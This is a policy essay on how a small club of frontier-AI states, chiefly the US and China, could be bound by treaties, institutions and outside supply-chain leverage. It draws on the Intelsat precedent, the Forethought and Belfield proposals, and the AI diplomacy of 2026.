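# Institutional designs for constraining a small club of frontier AI states

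## The few states that can build frontier AI, and what it would mean to bind them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some proposals for managing its dangers would let a few states keep building it while all others agree to abstain. Such an arrangement is a club, the states inside it are the incumbents, and the states it bars from frontier development are the excluded states. The nearest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and obliges its other parties not to acquire the weapons. No frontier AI club exists in law. Anyone who proposes one has to explain what would stop the incumbents from abusing a position that the rest of the world had helped them secure.

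### Why stop at a few states

Building a frontier model takes compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Compute is expensive, bulky and hard to hide. Training produces model weights, the numbers that the model learns, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model without repeating the training. Weights are stored as a file, so a thief can copy them, and no government can recall the copies.

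Computing power is also concentrated in a few countries. According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI estimated that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%. That leaves about 10% for all other countries. These shares don't measure talent or political will, but they do mean that any realistic club would have to include both the United States and China.

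The argument for limiting the number of developers starts with the worst dangers, which cross borders. The policy paper *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* names deliberate misuse and the loss of human control over autonomous systems, and argues that governments may be unable to protect their own citizens from either unless they cooperate. That supports cooperation in general, but supporters of a club add that the number of developers matters too. Each new developer might make a catastrophic mistake, has model weights that could be stolen, and gives its competitors a reason to hurry. Fewer sites are also easier to inspect.

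A toy calculation shows how risk grows with the number of developers. Suppose each developer independently has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. With two developers, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. With ten, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. These assumptions favor a small club, since real developers differ in care and copy each other's mistakes. The calculation also covers only accidents, not anything the two remaining developers might do on purpose.

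An incumbent could use its systems to attack other countries' networks, sell access on terms that the buyer cannot refuse, or cut a country off during a dispute. The excluded states would have given up the means to respond in kind. Some of this leverage already exists without a club. The US government decides which American chips China may buy, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. In the same report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few of the chips it may still buy because it is trying to develop its own. States under pressure try to become independent of their suppliers, and the members of a club would be asking most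 other countries to give up that option.

### The commitment problem

Political scientists call it a commitment problem when a state sincerely wants to make a promise but everyone can see that it will later have less reason to keep it. A frontier AI club would have an acute version of this problem, because the agreement itself would strengthen the state making the promise.

Suppose that states A and B are racing to build better systems. The race is costly and could end in catastrophe, so each expects an outcome worth 40 on some common scale. They would do better with a deal in which A keeps building, B stops, and A promises to share the gains evenly and never to turn its systems against B. Each would then get 50, so both prefer the deal when they sign it.

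Three years later, A has trained several more generations of models, while B's best engineers have moved abroad and B has built no new data centres. The deal has changed each state's outside option, which is what it can get by acting alone or leaving the agreement. A's has risen from 40 to 80, and B's has fallen from 40 to 10. A still gets 50 by keeping its word, so it would gain 30 by breaking it. B's only threat is to resume the race, and that no longer deters A.

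A may sign in good faith, but a later government may face different incentives. B can foresee this from the start, so it may refuse a deal that would have left both sides better off, or sign it and keep a secret programme going. The commitment problem should therefore worry even people who care only about safety and not about fairness, because excluded states have good reason not to abstain if nothing binds the incumbents.

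The problem gets worse the further and faster A's outside option improves. If other countries can reproduce each advance within months, A's lead never becomes large enough to tempt it to break its promises. If the lead compounds, A will be tempted to break almost any promise. Some leaders talk as if they expect the lead to compound. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes President Donald Trump telling reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins". SI is short for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI.

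When A signs, it has a reputation to lose in trade and alliances as well as in AI, which gives it a reason to comply. That reason weakens as A needs less from other countries. The club also has more than one incumbent, so rivals can watch each other and punish a member that cheats. But they can also strike bargains at the expense of countries excluded from the talks, so their rivalry does not make either of them a reliable guardian of a third country's interests.

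### Four tests of a check

A binding check is a rule or device that changes what an incumbent does when it would rather do otherwise. A cosmetic check is one that an incumbent can ignore, bypass or switch off at little cost. Most real checks fall somewhere between, and four questions help to place them:

1. *Access.* Can outsiders use the check without the incumbent's consent?
2. *Penalty.* What does the incumbent lose if it defies the check?
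3. *Bypass.* How cheaply can the incumbent get round it?
4. *Durability.* Does the check still work after the incumbent's capability has jumped?

In the example of A and B, A gains 30 by breaking its promise. Let L be the penalty for open defiance, q the probability that someone imposes it, and b the loss A would take by evading the promise quietly. A sensible incumbent that wants to cheat picks the route with the smaller expected loss, so the check holds only if q × L and b are both greater than 30.

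Suppose the treaty provides for trade sanctions worth 100, but imposing them takes a vote that A and its friends can usually defeat, so the probability q that they are imposed is 0.2. The expected penalty is 20, and A cheats. If the excluded states can impose the sanctions by themselves, q rises to 0.9 and the expected penalty to 90. A then complies, unless it can do the banned work in an undeclared data centre at a cost of 5, in which case the sanctions hardly matter. Now suppose A closes off that route and complies for some years, then makes a breakthrough that raises the value of acting alone from 80 to 150. Its gain from cheating rises from 30 to 100, so the expected penalty of 90 is no longer enough to deter it.

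Durability is the hardest of the four to judge in advance. A jump in AI capability that raises the reward for cheating may also shrink the penalty. For example, a state that imports chip-making equipment has much less to fear from a threat to withhold it once its AI systems have helped its engineers build their own.

Checks also differ in the kind of power they give. Blocking power is the ability to stop a decision, and compelling power is the ability to force a decision on a state that opposes it. If excluded states held enough votes in a club's council to defeat any motion, they could stop the council from raising the ceiling on model capability. But they could not make an incumbent open a laboratory to inspectors or ship medicines that its AI had helped to design, because defeating a motion does not oblige anyone to act.

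The power outsiders need therefore depends on what happens when no decision is made. If an incumbent may train a new model unless the council forbids it, outsiders need compelling power, which strong states almost never grant. Blocking power is enough if the incumbent needs a fresh permit to train, provided that it does not train without one. Much of the design work in this field consists of setting defaults so that outsiders need only blocking power.

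### Where things stand in late 2026

The United States and China, which any such club would have to include, have begun to talk to each other about AI. After Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it remained unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel and what each side would then have to tell the other. Bessent later said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (Reuters, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*, 2026).

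Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The US broadcaster VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included this. In a looser account, Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

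This is a very weak check on either country. Neither side has published a penalty for breaking the understanding, and third countries have no part in it. The dialogue may still do some good, since rivals are safer if they warn each other of accidents. But it binds nobody, and Bessent was frank that the United States meant to stay ahead. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also held a three-way summit that day, which unnerved smaller countries that fear a division of the world into spheres of influence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). They were worried chiefly about Ukraine, but a club of two or three AI powers would give them the same reason to worry.

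Some of the countries that a club would probably exclude have called for international controls on frontier AI that don't reserve its development for anyone. On 21 September, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They want mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

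The list has grown a little. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission a day later. Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026), although attending commits a government to less than signing does. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the launch signatories.

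France then launched its own text, the "Paris call", which six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and a group of AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed on 9 November. The companies promise some independent testing, early warnings and the shutdown of systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* gives the number of companies as ten, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) gives it as seven. BetaKit adds that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. Libnanews found that the French presidency's communiqué set neither a timetable nor sanctions, so the Paris call scores close to zero on the penalty test.

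The UN has also moved, but slowly. All 193 member states met in Geneva in July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but Tanner and colleagues report that its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The UN then held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*, the Finnish transport ministry said the summit's main message was that AI development should be human-centred and well governed and should spread its benefits more evenly.

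China has meanwhile founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). The ministry's wording does not make clear whether the 29 include China, for which Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed. Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan are among the founders. Unlike the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, the organisation is an intergovernmental body with a treaty and a headquarters. Its stated purposes are cooperation and the healthy, orderly development of AI, and the ministry mentions no limit on what any member, including China, may build. Kazakhstan also signed the Finnish-Norwegian appeal and joined Pax Silica, the US-led pact on chip and mineral supply chains,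 which suggests that a middle-sized state sees little reason yet to choose between them.

The US government has refused to accept outside rules. Trump told the UN in September that the United States would reject any globalist scheme for controlling AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued there against new structures of global governance. Both statements appear in Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, a Greek account of Wall Street Journal reporting, which adds that the governments pressing hardest for global safeguards mostly consume AI and do not host its leading developers. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump again said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted by VOA. But he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd.

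The two positions seem reconcilable. Trump objects to rules that other countries would write for the United States, but seems open to light ones that he settles with Xi. His domestic approach is also light. According to Tanner and colleagues, his June 2026 executive order relies on developers volunteering up to 30 days of access before release and expressly disclaims any mandatory licence. On this evidence, a small club that the US and Chinese governments designed for themselves is at least conceivable. A club in which excluded states could overrule either government would require Washington to change its position substantially, and Xi has given no public sign that he would accept one either.

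## The case for binding the club by treaty and charter

People who want to bind a frontier AI club by treaty argue that accepting limits can benefit the leading state, and Washington might come to accept them if it believed this. A leading state that uses its power without restraint frightens other states, which then arm themselves and look for other partners. If it accepts some limits, other states have less reason to resist, and it may end up with an order that still suits it after its lead has shrunk.

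### Why a strong state might tie its own hands

*After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) gives the best-known version of the argument, based on the settlements that followed major wars between 1648 and 1945. A war leaves the winner with a windfall of power, which it can use to dominate the other states, abandon them, or build a lasting order that they accept. Winners have often had good reason to build an order. But weaker states can't be sure that the winner won't dominate or abandon them later, so it has to reassure them first.

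The winning state accepts limits on how it may use its power, and in return the weaker states commit themselves to rules that mostly suit the winner. The winner gives up some immediate gains but gets cooperation that it doesn't have to keep forcing or buying. Ikenberry compares this to a constitution, under which a party that wins an election cannot use its victory to abolish the opposition, so the losers can safely accept defeat. In his phrase, constitutional orders "limit the returns to power".

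The trade works only if leaving is hard. Otherwise the weak could not rely on the winner's promises, and the winner could not count on the weak to stay. Ikenberry calls institutions that are hard to leave "sticky". Governments build routines, offices and further agreements around an institution, and each addition makes it harder to abandon.

Weaker states also need a way to influence how the leader uses its power between treaty negotiations. Ikenberry (2005), in *Power and liberal order*, credits the American political system with providing much of this influence. Foreign governments can watch and lobby Washington as it makes policy, so its decisions surprise them less often.

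The bargain is easier to strike when the gap in power is wide, because the leader has more to offer and the others have more to fear. It is also easier among democracies, which Ikenberry thinks can bind themselves more credibly than other states. After 1815 Britain tried to build binding institutions with partners that included Russia under Tsar Alexander, but the proposed security guarantee failed because those states could not make believable commitments. After 1945 the United States dealt mainly with democracies and led the creation of the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods institutions (the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank). Ikenberry considers this settlement the closest fit to his model, though he grants that none fits it completely. He also observes that the United States tried to lock others in while leaving itself as free as possible.

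Ikenberry would reply to the earlier example of A and B that 80 is too high a payoff for A breaking its promise, because it assumes that everyone else tolerates this. If other states respond by withholding equipment, engineers and customers, and this reduces A's payoff by 35, then acting alone is worth only 45, and A does better to keep its word for 50. The case for a charter depends on such resistance harming states that break their promises, and continuing to do so over time.

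### What the United States gave up in Intelsat

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, is a favourite precedent among advocates of an AI treaty. Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to very advanced AI, gives a detailed history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites. AT&T, which ran most American telephone services, wanted to build its own global satellite system. US officials expected AT&T's system to serve mainly rich countries, and they wanted one that reached the developing world, where they were competing with Moscow for influence. In 1962 Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act, which set up a private company, COMSAT, to build a global system with other countries.

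The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements establishing Intelsat in August 1964. Washington had kept the talks out of the UN, partly because it expected developing countries to insist on one vote per state. Members put in capital and paid for the service, and in return received a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. COMSAT managed the system.

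Votes followed each member's use of the system, which the parties estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States a little over 60%. The agreements capped the combined votes of all later members at 17%, so the American share could never fall below 50.5% and no decision could pass against American wishes. (Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1%, but the cap and the floor imply something closer to 61%.) But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For budgets, contracts, launches and satellites, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice members took most decisions unanimously.

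The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology. They accepted the 1964 terms because the agreements obliged Washington to convene talks on a permanent arrangement. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans expected better terms later, and the American negotiators tried to prolong the interim period as much as they could.

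The talks opened in February 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much of the system the United States used. COMSAT lost management of the system, with a handover period until 1979. Members also gained a procedure for setting up separate regional systems, which the interim agreements had not allowed.

The United States had done well by the time it lost its majority, and it had already made the choices that mattered most to it. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The Soviet Union launched its rival, Intersputnik, only in 1971, and it stayed small. Washington had also got the kind of satellite it wanted, which stays above one point on the Earth and works with simple ground stations, instead of AT&T's lower-orbiting design.

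Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade before competition weakened it. Domestic systems appeared in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone business in the 1990s. Its rules barred it from charging different prices in different places, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too. After the Cold War, the United States also had less reason to court the developing world. Rich countries withdrew their support, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

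The Intelsat case is good evidence that a dominant state will sign away its majority and abide by the result. It is weaker evidence about technology that a state needs for its security, because the United States bound itself over a commercial service and kept the most sensitive uses outside it. Armed forces built their own classified satellite systems, and American export rules for military technology made it hard for Intelsat to learn from them.

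### An Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026 the same group, Forethought, published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which applies the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It is a work-in-progress note with a draft treaty attached. The plan is deliberately concrete, though its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

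The plan has nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because the semiconductor industry depends on them. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but is not a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join. China could become an ordinary member, but Forethought assumes that Washington would not accept it as a founder.

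The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them, or just under 2% each on average. Another 23% would be for sale in stages to other countries and companies. The last 10% would go to states "in good standing", half of it divided equally among them and half by population. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would have no vote. The United States could therefore settle routine matters alone, while major decisions would need a two-thirds majority.

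The summary of the plan describes a ban on members training frontier models outside the project, but the draft treaty is looser. It lets a member train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training) if the project approves and can verify that the model won't be able to do much of the work of AI research. The project could move the FLOP threshold as the technology changes. The strictness of the ban would therefore depend on who controlled the approvals.

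A state outside the project is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train such a model without permission and has not attacked a member. It gets restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Other outside states are cut off from all AI-related trade. The project decides which states are in good standing, and Forethought describes no outside body that a state could appeal to.

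For most countries the share of profits would be modest. Suppose 150 states are in good standing, and one of them has 60 million people, or 1% of their combined population. It would hold about 0.08% of the equity. If the project paid out $1 trillion in a year, that country would receive about $830 million, or roughly $14 per person. The United States would receive $520 billion, although it would also have put up most of the capital. Access to models and trade might be worth far more to the poorer country than the dividend, but those are also the benefits members could most easily withhold in a dispute.

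Forethought gives several reasons why the United States might agree. Its allies would share the cost of training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Foreign engineers who might not want to help build an American monopoly could be more willing to join the project. American buyers would get priority for advanced chips, and the allies could press their own suppliers to expand production and to refuse customers in states not in good standing. Above all, the plan would give the United States a monopoly that it largely controlled. Allies could also threaten to withhold what the project needs, though Forethought concedes that such threats are "far outside the current realm of likelihood".

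Much depends on what American leaders believe about AI. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity did, they will care mainly about sharing costs. If they expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, they and their allies might accept far more drastic terms. Forethought thinks the project is more likely to happen if leaders hold the second view, but that they are more likely to hold the first. Trump's remark in November that whoever wins superintelligence wins suggests he may be closer to the second view than Forethought expected. That could hurt the plan as easily as help it, because a president who thinks the winner takes everything has less reason to share.

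Forethought admits the plan's main moral weakness, calling the membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It argues that nothing broader may be feasible, and that the realistic alternative is one country making every decision. It tentatively judges the project feasible. China looks like the bigger difficulty, because joining would mean giving up independent frontier development and accepting an American majority, which no Chinese government seems likely to do. If China refused, the charter would constrain the United States in its dealings with its allies, but the race between the two countries with most of the world's computing power would continue.

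### A partnership without votes

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a looser arrangement. The United States, its democratic allies and the leading AI companies would pool money to train frontier models in data centres on American soil, under American security. Taiwan would be a full partner. The arrangement is modelled on the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which allies helped to pay for the F-35 and received access and contracts in proportion to their contributions. The project would have first claim on the newest chips, and perhaps eventually the only claim, but private developers would not be banned from frontier training.

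Belfield doesn't expect Washington to accept voting rules that might cause gridlock or let its partners outvote it. Instead, it would consult them and then decide. Partners could influence it by bargaining before they joined, objecting afterwards and, if that failed, taking their money and resources elsewhere. He also argues that having partners would reassure rivals such as China, since it is hard to secretly persuade several governments and companies to support a surprise attack.

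On routine matters the two plans would work much the same way, because the United States would hold a majority of the votes under Forethought's plan and make the decisions itself under Belfield's. On the largest questions, such as whether to release a model's weights, the other founding members in Forethought's plan could block the United States, while the partners in Belfield's could only threaten to leave. Even so, Belfield ranks his version last for feasibility, behind private development and a purely American project, though he ranks it first on legitimacy, safety and most of his other criteria.

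### What happens if the lead doesn't fade

Forethought points to two differences between AI and satellites that should make a deal easier to reach. The United States could have built a satellite system largely by itself, but its AI industry depends on TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced chips. The gains from AI could also be so large that even a small share would be worth having. Both points help explain why Washington might sign, but they are weaker evidence that it would keep its word after a breakthrough. Forethought notes that the dependence could end if the United States built up its own chip industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI.

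Intelsat's renegotiation worked because all the parties expected the American lead to shrink. The United States therefore gave up little by trading later influence for speed and control at the start. A state that expects its lead to grow has much less reason to offer that trade, as Forethought acknowledges.

In *Equilibrium Trade Regimes*, Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas (2025) find the same condition in a formal model of trade, where the leading country chooses between a regime based on rules and one based on power, and leadership changes over time. Only a dominant country can move the world from power to rules. After that, leaders may keep the rules because they expect to lose their position one day and will then want the protection. In the model, this holds only if the rules are not too costly to set up, countries are patient and leadership changes often.

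Turnover in leadership matters because a state that expects to stay ahead has less reason to keep a deal. Suppose that state A gets 50 a year for as long as it keeps the deal. If it breaks the deal, it gets 80 in years when it leads and 10 in years when a rival leads and treats A as A treated others. If A expects to lead half the time, breaking the deal brings an average of 45 a year, so it is better off keeping its word. If it expects to lead nine years in ten, breaking the deal brings an average of 73. A is better off breaking the deal if it expects to lead more than about 57% of the time. A frontier AI system that helps to build its successor could raise a leader's expectations well past that point, and the protection of rules would then be worth very little to that leader.

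The Manhattan Project may be a closer precedent for a decisive technology than Intelsat is. As Belfield recounts, Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but the United States kept them out of the decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. Partners in an AI project would have to fear the same treatment, although one wartime case doesn't prove that Washington would repeat it.

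Scholars doubted the general theory from the start. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's account of restraint after wars but doubted that institutions such as NATO limit what a dominant state can do. By 2005 Ikenberry worried that the United States, with no rival after the Cold War, found it easier to act alone. He revisited the book's arguments in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), testing them against the Iraq War, the rise of China and what he called the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order.

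Ikenberry's theory best suits a project among allied democracies, but such a project leaves out China and so does not stop the AI race. A club that included China might stop it, but Ikenberry would expect its members' promises to be less credible.

The best time to sign a charter would be early, while the United States still needs its allies' chips and nobody knows how long its lead will last, but that is also when American leaders are least likely to think they need one. Forethought's 2025 history left open how members could enforce an agreement against a member that had gained a decisive advantage. The 2026 plan gives every founder access to kill switches in the data centres and divides the encrypted model weights among them, rather than relying on votes, in case the United States takes full control after AGI arrives. Intelsat didn't need such precautions because the worst the United States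 could have done by defecting was to run its own satellites.

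## The case for checks that outsiders hold in their own hands

The reasoning behind Forethought's kill switches also supports the stronger claim that if an incumbent can refuse, delay or outvote a check, it will do so when the check matters. On this view, a check constrains an incumbent only if outsiders can penalize it without its permission.

In the earlier example of A and B, this is a claim about q, the probability that someone imposes the penalty. A council vote, a fine or an inspection visit needs some cooperation from the state under suspicion, which can therefore push q towards zero. An export ban doesn't need that cooperation. The Dutch government, for example, can refuse a licence for a chip-making machine without giving Washington a vote on the decision.

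Supporters of a charter already rely on such checks, because their case depends on other states punishing a broken promise. A treaty remains useful because it lets suppliers agree in advance on what counts as a breach, but the suppliers have to enforce it. Their leverage may even grow for a while as an incumbent pulls ahead, because each new generation of models has needed more chips than the last.

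### Who supplies what

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled market shares for each step in the AI supply chain, mostly for 2025:

| Input | Main suppliers | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Fabrication of the most advanced processors | Taiwan | 92% |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory | TSMC (Taiwan) | about 90% |
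| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | about 100% together |
| Silicon wafers | five firms | 90% |
| AI accelerators, the processors that run AI | Nvidia (US) | 86% |
| Primary gallium, a metal used in some chips | China | 99% |

Akimitsu's 92% figure for Taiwan comes partly from a 2021 study, so it may be out of date. Japan's Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are among the major wafer makers, and Japanese firms are also important in photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Germany's Zeiss makes the optics inside ASML's machines, as Casteels (2026) explains in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*.

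These inputs are a small part of the cost of the final product, so Akimitsu argues that a higher price would barely matter. Losing an input altogether would hurt, so a supplier that wants to pressure an incumbent has to stop shipping or credibly threaten to. SK Hynix has about 57% of the market for high-bandwidth memory, and Akimitsu's figures imply that Samsung and Micron have just over a fifth each. If South Korea stopped both of its firms from exporting, American buyers would be left with only Micron's share.

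Cutting off finished chips would constrain an incumbent soonest, and Taiwan has most of the power to do so. The incumbent could keep running the chips it had, but its stock would stop growing at once. Losing new EUV machines would have little effect at first, because existing factories would keep making chips. AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can produce them for many, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

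### The threats on Forethought's list

Forethought listed "sticks" that other countries could use to bring the United States into a joint project. These countries could also use them later to make it keep its commitments. Suppliers could withhold processors, EUV machines or other equipment from the United States, or could supply China instead. Governments could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects and close their markets to American AI. Some could threaten cyber attacks, strikes on data centres or even war. Others could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker, or buy up chips and release them only to an international project.

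Forethought thinks such threats would become more plausible if governments believed that AGI was close and feared losing all their power. It adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because its plan asks so little of the United States. Enforcement, however, takes a strong threat, because it means stopping a government that is about to seize a decisive advantage.

The threats vary considerably in quality. A ban on working for American projects would be hard to enforce against engineers who already live in California and could change citizenship. Selling to China would get Washington's attention because it would shift the balance between the two likely incumbents, but it would provoke the harshest response.

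Closing a market is more practical, at least for the European Union. Its public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The EU also has a legal tool for the purpose, the Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023, which allows countermeasures against foreign pressure if a qualified majority of member states agrees. The EU had never used it when CSIS's *How Could Europe Respond to Future U.S. Threats to Greenland?* was published.

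The EU came close to using the instrument in January 2026. Trump threatened eight European countries with a 10% tariff, rising to 25%, in the dispute over Greenland, and Ma (2026) reported that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, was pushing for its use. Trump then dropped his demand to own Greenland, which averted a trade war, as Gros (2026) recounts in *Europe's Best Tools for Countering Trump*. The threat of retaliation may have helped, but Trump could have had other reasons. Inan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Europe's Trump Cards* that Europe has more leverage than it thinks, though they too say the instrument still needs to be made credible.

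### A rival programme

The most ambitious option is to build frontier AI without the incumbents. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that "bridge powers" do this together. These are countries with substantial AI talent, data and compute that can't sustain frontier development alone. They leave the choice of founding members open, though most of their examples are European.

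The paper argues that states without frontier AI must either depend on American or Chinese systems, which their owners can restrict or degrade, or do without and fall behind. A joint programme could change this without leading the field. In the example of A and B, it would raise B's outside option above 10, because B would have a usable system of its own. It would also reduce A's payoff from acting alone to below 80, because A would have less to withhold.

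The blueprint projects that the hardware for a leading AI cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, up from $0.5 billion. The blueprint cautions that these figures are extrapolations from past growth. They cover one cluster and one run, whereas a leading company may pay for several in a year. Anthropic's chief executive had expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion as early as 2026.

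The paper doesn't give the number of chips the programme would need, but it shows the size of the gap. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other G7 countries together had 79,000, or about 7% of the American total. The paper's plan for narrowing the gap relies on five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

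That schedule has slipped. Brookings reports that the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven sites in July 2026, with up to €10 billion of public money and a target of at least €20 billion from investors, and that the first sites are not expected to operate until about mid-2028. Split evenly among seven sites, the total of roughly $35 billion comes to $5 billion each, a quarter of the blueprint's estimate for the cost of a single leading cluster that year. The money would cover one such cluster if governments spent it all at one site, but Brookings finds that they still compete to host the computers.

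The other evidence for feasibility is mixed. The paper cites DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. By its count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left those countries decades ago and may have no wish to return, so it doesn't show how many the programme could hire.

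A more basic weakness is that access to compute means, in practice, American-made processors, according to the endnotes. Japan's Noetra project has the same problem, since Brookings says its planned cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Washington could hold up either project by refusing export licences, so the programme would still need the incumbent's permission to get its chips. Chips already delivered would keep working for a few years, so Forethought's idea of buying them early seems more useful than it first appears.

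Under a club arrangement, excluded states would have promised not to build frontier AI, so a rival programme would break the agreement it was meant to protect. They could instead keep data centres running ordinary services and engineers training smaller models, ready to switch to frontier development if an incumbent cheated. This reserve would deter cheating only if it could catch up quickly, and each year of abstaining would make that harder.

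### What suppliers risk by acting

Suppliers can act without the incumbent's consent, but fear of retaliation may stop them. Suppose a supplier expects to lose 25 if the United States breaks its promise and dominates. Cutting off the United States would prevent this, but the supplier would lose 15 in sales and 20 from American retaliation. It won't lose 35 to avoid losing 25, and the United States knows this. If four suppliers act together and the United States has to spread the same retaliation among them, each loses 15 in sales and 5 from retaliation. That total of 20 is less than 25, so the cut-off becomes worthwhile. This supports Forethought's advice that other democracies form a coalition before they approach the United States.

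Real suppliers face several forms of retaliation. Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and much of Europe rely on American military support. Clingendael's *Coercive Extractivism* (2026) describes how the Trump administration already uses Europe's economic and security dependence to extract concessions. Brookings expects that even a modest joint effort by middle powers could lead Washington to threaten licence conditions on advanced chips or to use its security relationships to discourage members. Brookings argues against using supply positions to apply pressure at all, because that would invite the confrontation these countries want to avoid.

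The Dutch case suggests that ASML gives Europe limited leverage. According to Casteels, ASML builds the light source for its machines in San Diego, and less than 1% of its 2025 revenue came from Europe. The US foreign direct product rule lets Washington control goods made abroad with American technology. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American export controls or face a much wider version of that rule. The Dutch government sent a delegation to lobby against the bill. The Netherlands has restricted ASML's exports before, but it did so against China and at Washington's urging.

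The United States has shown that it can use its own chokepoints first. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most advanced models. Brookings reports that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Casteels, Europeans lost access for nearly three weeks.

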